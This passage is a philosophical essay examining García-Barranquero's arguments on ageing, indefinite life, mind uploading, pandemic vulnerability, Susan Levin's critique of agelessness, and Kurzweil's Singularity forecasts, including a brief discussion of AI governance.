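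The charge of fallacy against Bostrom also weakens, because Hauskeller equates a desire for indefinite life extension with a desire to live forever. The woman of eighty could have the first without the second. She does not want all the days to come, but she might not want anyone to fix the last one in advance, since on any good day she would like to see the next. Her daily wish does not strictly imply this, because she might find it comforting to know that her life has a limit. But the step from that wish to wanting no fixed end is much smaller than the step to wanting endless life.

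A better reason to worry about obligatory immortality is that uploaded people might not control the computer they run on. Whoever ran it could refuse to switch it off, and someone could use a backup to restore a person who had chosen deletion. This risk would count against Kurzweil's promise even if every transhumanist sincerely wanted death to be optional. García-Barranquero touches on it when he asks whether people could totally cease to exist after uploading, but he does not develop the question.

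The argument about X and Y is also a problem for indefinite life. Without ageing, death would still happen, but it would no longer come closer with every decade. Retirement, the succession of generations and the sense that some things must be done before it is too late would all change. If life depends on death as closely as García-Barranquero says, this change in our relation to death should also turn Y into Y′.

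He partly answers this by saying that Y already changes from day to day, and that he asks only that he and the people around him still recognise it. Gradual change could meet that requirement. A man of 400 would recognise the life he had at 399, though he might have little in common with himself at 40. But a sufficiently slow path to a posthuman condition, such as the one Brennan proposes, would also meet it.

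### The exchange with Susan Levin

Susan Levin, a philosopher at Smith College, doubts that anyone can make these comparisons. In *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (Levin, 2024), she criticises transhumanists for being sure that a life without ageing would be better. She also criticises Leon Kass and the philosopher Hans Jonas, who call mortality a blessing, for being sure that such a life would be worse.

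Levin bases her argument about public policy on Immanuel Kant, who held that people can know only what they could possibly experience, and that they experience everything, including themselves, in time. On her reading, people can therefore conceive of their own existence only as finite. They can understand a longer life, such as an average of ninety years, because it is more of what they already know, but they can describe an ageless or infinite life only by what it would lack. She accuses Bostrom of shifting from one to the other. He begins with a claim people can understand, that maturity takes longer than seven decades, and ends by calling any death before the heat death of the universe premature if one's life is good. Levin concludes that a government could not rationally prioritize the pursuit of agelessness.

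For individuals, Levin uses the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, one that teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and may change what they care about most. They cannot work out its value beforehand, so they cannot choose it on the grounds that it will be better. Paul's example is someone deciding whether to become a vampire, whose friends have become vampires and recommend it. Levin thinks the choice to stop ageing is harder because there are no such friends to ask. Someone choosing a career can at least talk to people who have it.

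The Kantian argument depends heavily on treating "ageless" and "immortal" as interchangeable. Levin acknowledges that accidents could still kill people who did not age, but she equates the two words because ageing is the cause of death that most preoccupies people. With any steady risk of accident, though, an ageless life would almost certainly end, and at every birthday the person would have lived a finite number of years. Levin herself thinks that ageless people would probably keep the human way of thinking about time. It is also not obvious that people who experience things in succession can conceive only of a succession that ends. Her argument from Paul does not depend on life being infinite and is harder to answer.

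García-Barranquero and Llorca Albareda reply that an ageless body need not be posthuman. They argue that biological ageing, the deterioration of the body, brings nothing valuable, and that whatever is good about growing older comes from chronological ageing, the passing of the years. Levin borrows Martha Nussbaum's contrast between "external transcendence", leaving human limits behind, and "internal transcendence", becoming better within them. García-Barranquero and Llorca Albareda answer that biological ageing is bad for people, who may need biotechnology to achieve internal transcendence. They conclude that it is rational to think an ageless body would be better.

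*Is Ageing Undesirable?* (García-Barranquero, Llorca Albareda and Díaz-Cobacho, 2023) already draws the distinction between years and deterioration. Räsänen objected in *When biological ageing is desirable?* that biological ageing sometimes has desirable aspects. García-Barranquero and his co-authors replied in *Is ageing still undesirable?* (2024) that one of Räsänen's arguments relies on a dubious conception of ageing and the other leads to an absurd conclusion.

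A grandmother's old friendships clearly come from the years she has lived and not from biological changes such as stiff joints, but other goods are harder to assign to one or the other. Levin thinks that people live with an awareness that life is finite, which leads them to choose priorities and to prize relationships they know will not last. The passing years may matter partly because they bring death closer, which they would not do for someone who does not age. Stopping biological ageing might therefore remove something valuable that García-Barranquero and Llorca Albareda attribute to the passing of time alone.

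Levin maintained her position in a reply in the same issue of the journal, with a title that begins "Reaffirming the Irrationality" (Smith College, *Susan B. Levin*). According to Smith College's *Professor Susan B. Levin Publishes New Research* (2025), the original article and the reply both explore why the quest for agelessness is irrational and harmful to human flourishing.

García-Barranquero had used a similar argument himself in 2021, when he asked, "How can I accept what I can hardly imagine?" He meant uploading, but Levin could ask the same about a life without ageing. He can consistently reject her argument if an ageless body is close enough to present life for people to imagine it and an upload is not. The 2021 article allows for this, since it accepts an unending life as long as the meaning of that life stays very similar to today's. But he would then have to weaken the argument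 about X and Y to allow that people might still be able to judge life after a large change in how they die.

In 2021 he also treated the value of more life as dependent on the person and the moment, whereas in 2024 he and Llorca Albareda defend the general claim that an ageless body would be better. These views are compatible as long as the condition of the body is kept separate from the length of life, because a body that works well can be better even for someone who does not want many more years in it.

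By Levin's standard, the word "nightmare" is harder to justify. If people cannot imagine life as an upload, they cannot be confident that it would be terrible, just as Kass and Jonas cannot be confident that immortality would be worse than mortal life. People could still refuse an irreversible gamble with unknown odds. This gives García-Barranquero a good reason to prefer indefinite life, because someone who tried it and came to hate it could stop. An upload would have the same advantage if it had a way out, which Kurzweil promises.

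## Vulnerability, progress and the promises of technology

People who stopped ageing could still die of an infection. García-Barranquero discusses this kind of vulnerability most fully in a 2022 article on COVID-19 that he wrote with Diéguez. They define vulnerability as a condition that all human beings share, whatever their economic, social or medical situation: many things inside and outside the body can harm them, so they can die at any moment. Following the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, they add that vulnerability makes people prone to die of causes they do not control.

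Most people know they are vulnerable without feeling it. García-Barranquero and Diéguez quote Michael Hauskeller's remark that although he could in theory die at any moment, he does not feel very vulnerable at all. Many people began to feel vulnerable in 2020, when a trip to the supermarket became a risk and videos of crowded morgues reached people far from the worst outbreaks. García-Barranquero and Diéguez call this experience "pandemic vulnerability" and think globalisation made it distinctive, because it spread both the virus and news of its effects.

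Their main claim is that the pandemic had a "double effect" on the debate about transhumanism, giving both transhumanists and their critics new reasons for what they already believed.

### What each side took from the pandemic

Zoltan Istvan, an American transhumanist politician, wrote on Twitter that the coronavirus was helping the world understand why belief in transhumanism was necessary and just. García-Barranquero and Diéguez use the Transhumanist Declaration to reconstruct the reasoning behind such statements. On this reasoning, the number of deaths showed that medicine was not ready. Vaccines would probably defeat this virus but were not guaranteed to defeat a different one, so people had a duty to improve themselves beyond what medicine could offer.

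Physical enhancement might have made people more resistant to the virus. Cognitive enhancement might have helped them understand the outbreak sooner, or even anticipate it. Emotional enhancement could have helped them endure lockdown in better spirits, and moral enhancement might have led them to pay more attention to how their behaviour affected others. Transhumanists also argue that a worse pandemic is always possible, and that if humanity only reacts to disasters, it may eventually face one it cannot survive.

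The critics draw the opposite lesson from the same events. They think a simple biological entity exposed how little control people have over their health. Before the pandemic, the media were enthusiastic about genetics, artificial intelligence and the science of ageing, and people discussed the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars. Then doctors had to choose which patients would get a ventilator, and the first defences were lockdown and social distancing, which required little technology.

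They also find something good in shared vulnerability, because facing the same danger helped people recognise someone else's pain as their own. Nurses worked shifts of more than 24 hours, lorry drivers kept households supplied, and some people died protecting others.

These examples are better evidence for the value of solidarity than for the value of vulnerability. Nobody would prolong an epidemic to keep people kind, and a doctor immune to a disease can still care about a patient who has it. The critics would have to show that compassion would fade in a much safer population, but the article offers no evidence of that.

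### Reducing vulnerability without abolishing it

García-Barranquero and Diéguez take a position between the two sides. They want more research on the diseases that kill the most people, especially in poor countries, as well as better public health systems and more help for people the crisis hurt economically. They do not think this requires less privacy or more power for companies and governments. They also leave room for human enhancement in future medicine. Following the philosopher Alfredo Marcos, they want people to recognise vulnerability and reduce it, without resigning themselves to it or expecting to eliminate it. Some vulnerability would remain, and they regard it as a valuable part of being human.

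This implies a modest view of human nature. Humans are organisms, and the body that lets them live as they do also exposes them to harm. This view describes what people are like but does not rule out changing it. Bioconservatives give human nature more authority. In *¿Podremos vencer a la muerte?*, Diéguez (2019) describes critics who think awareness of death gives a life its meaning and narrative shape. The Italian philosopher Davide Sisto compares death to a sculptor who carves one particular person out of all the lives that person could have led. Someone who lived forever might live out every possibility and so be nobody in particular. Diéguez says he is not at all sure that such criticisms are right.

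In the pandemic article, he and García-Barranquero leave the bioconservatives out. They think the two camps are too far apart for a fruitful discussion, and that the current debate is more about transhumanism's assumptions than about ideological or religious narratives.

García-Barranquero and Diéguez are closer to bioconservatism than this suggests. They also write that we want to be human and therefore have no choice but to accept our mortality, and they cite the bioethicist Henk ten Have for the view that eliminating all vulnerability would erase humanity as people now understand it. Leon Kass could accept both statements. However, Kass would leave the human life cycle alone, while García-Barranquero and Diéguez refuse to resign themselves to vulnerabilities that reduce autonomy and quality of life. Ageing and almost every disease do that, and the two philosophers do not explain which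 vulnerabilities are still valuable, apart from the possibility of dying.

Ageing would have been a good test case. The risk of dying from COVID-19 rose steeply with age, so a drug that kept older people's immune systems working well could have saved many lives. García-Barranquero had devoted his thesis to defending treatments of this kind, but the article does not develop the connection. García-Barranquero and Diéguez say that transhumanists go too far in thinking technology could almost eliminate vulnerability "or, at least," substantially reduce it, but an effective treatment for ageing would do the latter.

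They also overstate the transhumanist goal. They take the Declaration to point towards complete invulnerability, which they think would require leaving the body. The Declaration names only particular limits to overcome, such as ageing. Leaving the body would not make anyone invulnerable, because an uploaded mind would depend on machines that can fail.

### Did transhumanism lose credibility?

Near the end of the article, García-Barranquero and Diéguez write that the ideology coming from Silicon Valley has lost credibility and that many people doubt its assumptions. They cite no survey or comparison of opinion before and after the pandemic. Their evidence about the debate is mostly writing by committed transhumanists and critics, which cannot show what other people came to think.

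The claim is also hard to reconcile with the double effect. If the pandemic strengthened both sides, it is not obvious why one of them should have lost credibility. García-Barranquero and Diéguez could answer that the pandemic affected groups differently, since they say that fear would strengthen transhumanism among its most devoted followers and that the pandemic cooled the enthusiasm of academics and the media. Opinion may well have split this way, but only data on each group could establish that.

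The article's claim that the pandemic gave both sides *good* reasons is also doubtful. An event is evidence for one view over another only if it was more likely on the first view than on the second. Transhumanists and their critics already agreed that viruses can kill large numbers of people, so the outbreak was about equally likely on both views. It made vulnerability vivid, but the two sides disagree mainly about what people should do about vulnerability, which the outbreak alone could not settle.

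The vaccines are more informative, because they are evidence of what technology can achieve. García-Barranquero and Diéguez acknowledge that scientists developed them quickly, and credit years of earlier work in virology and related fields. A transhumanist could add that a vaccine gives healthy people a resistance they did not have before, which resembles a small physical enhancement. The critics can fairly reply that it came from conventional biomedicine. The success of the vaccines is therefore a reason to trust medical research, including research on ageing, but it gives little reason to expect mind uploading.

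### Kurzweil's dates and curves

García-Barranquero and Diéguez also criticise transhumanists for listing goals and attaching firm dates to them, because science develops unpredictably and an event such as a pandemic can change its direction. Ray Kurzweil is the clearest example of a transhumanist who sets such dates. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) begins from the idea that earlier generations expected the future to be much like their present. He thinks people still make this mistake because they overlook exponential growth.

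A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* years. If computing power doubles every two years, as in one version of Moore's law, it grows about 33,000-fold in thirty years, compared with about a million-fold if it doubles every eighteen months. Long-range forecasts therefore depend heavily on the assumed doubling time, even if the growth never slows.

Kurzweil extends the pattern from computer chips to technology in general. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he treats the resulting "law" as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. He accepts that any single technology eventually levels off, but expects a new one to take over and sustain the overall growth. Diéguez replies that this succession must also end, and that nobody knows whether it will end before or after machines become powerful enough to transform human life. Kurzweil says it will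 end after, but Diéguez finds no argument for this beyond Kurzweil's confidence in his own law.

The mathematics supports Diéguez here. Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-shaped curve, such as *K*/(1 + *ae*^(−*rt*)), where *K* is the ceiling. While the quantity is far below *K*, this curve is almost the same as the exponential (*K*/*a*)*e*^(*rt*), so early data can give a good estimate of the growth rate but very little information about the ceiling.

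An exponential curve does not supply a date for the Singularity either. In mathematics, a singularity can mean a point at which a function goes to infinity, but an exponential function has a finite value at every time. The year 2045 must therefore come from a decision about how much growth would count as a Singularity, and Kurzweil's figures for this vary. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting a billionfold increase in effective intelligence by 2045, while the publisher of his 2024 book describes the increase as a millionfold. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes "many millions-fold" from the same book. Growing from a millionfold to a billionfold takes about ten more doublings, which should change the date, but the date given remains 2045.

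These objections do not apply to every argument for a Singularity. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, cites a distinction between three ideas: accelerating change, which he associates with Kurzweil; an "event horizon", associated with the writer Vernor Vinge; and an "intelligence explosion", associated with the mathematician I. J. Good. Good's idea, from 1965, is that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Such an explosion does not require a smooth trend beforehand and could follow decades of slow progress. To answer Good, a critic would have to show that machines cannot design better successors in this way, or that each improvement would be smaller than the last.

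Scientific unpredictability is also a problem for confident sceptics. Diéguez writes that nobody knows what lies more than two or three decades ahead, but García-Barranquero forecasts in his thesis, probably correctly, that the "death of death" will not arrive in the coming decades.

The problem with Kurzweil's forecasts is mainly their certainty, not their dates. Diéguez himself cites a study in *The Lancet* that projected a rise of 4.4 years in life expectancy by 2040, or more than seven in the best scenario. The study included alternative scenarios and allowed for error. In the pandemic article, García-Barranquero and Diéguez sensibly recommend making forecasts but avoiding prophecies presented as facts.

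Their suspicion of Silicon Valley needs a similar qualification. Diéguez reports that Google founded Calico in 2013 to study anti-ageing therapies, and that Human Longevity began the same year with 300 million dollars. He thinks some technology magnates want to live longer themselves, and that investors expect the health business to grow. These interests are a good reason to examine the companies' promises carefully, but they do not make the promises false. Private companies also do some of the work that García-Barranquero supports. In 2018, for example, Unity Biotechnology began a trial of a therapy intended to clear damaged cells from the body. The trial had forty osteoarthritis patients.

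### The Singularity chapter of 2023

Diéguez and García-Barranquero (2023) apply this scepticism to artificial intelligence in *The Singularity, Superintelligent Machines, and Mind Uploading*, the last chapter of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Lara and Deckers. They examine definitions of artificial general superintelligence, roughly a machine that greatly exceeds human intelligence in all areas, and ask whether such machines would cooperate or conflict with people. They consider mind uploading a very remote possibility, and think it would leave the problem of personal identity unsolved even if it worked.

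They conclude that the future depends largely on how well people govern AI, and that neither automated systems nor their makers should have the final say in critical decisions. This advice applies even if superintelligence never arrives, since quite limited systems can already make harmful decisions about people. Intropi (2026), in *Review of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the chapter as a call for a sound empirical discussion of whether the Singularity is a realistic possibility, which would help to reduce the hype.

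Diéguez and García-Barranquero describe the Singularity as the emergence of superintelligent machines that take control of the world. Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, defines it somewhat differently, by the pace of technological change, and expects people to combine their own brain power with that of machines. Showing that machines will never want to rule the world would therefore not refute his forecast. Diéguez himself had already distinguished, in 2016, between creating an artificial superintelligence and enhancing human intelligence by merging with machines.

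The empirical discussion has changed a lot since the chapter appeared in 2023, when general-purpose chatbots were still new. By late 2026, general-purpose models could write and test large amounts of software, help solve research problems in mathematics and carry out parts of AI research.

Forecasts of superintelligence are now much harder to dismiss. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI looks far less fanciful than it did in 2016, and Good's argument requires machines that do AI research well. This gives less support to Kurzweil's general law, because a forecast can come true for reasons other than the ones its author gave. The case for governing AI also becomes more urgent.

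Progress in AI could also bring mind uploading closer if it speeds up neuroscience, so the judgement that uploading is very remote may need revising. But this progress might not settle whether an upload would be conscious or would be the same person as the original. A conscious upload and an unconscious one might both describe the original person's childhood and insist that they were that person, so their behaviour would not show which one was conscious.

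*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a procedure in which technicians gradually replace parts of the brain instead of scanning the whole brain at once. Survival may seem more plausible with gradual replacement because there is no single moment when a copy takes the person's place. More capable AI might make either procedure more accurate, but technicians still could not tell from that accuracy whether the person had survived.
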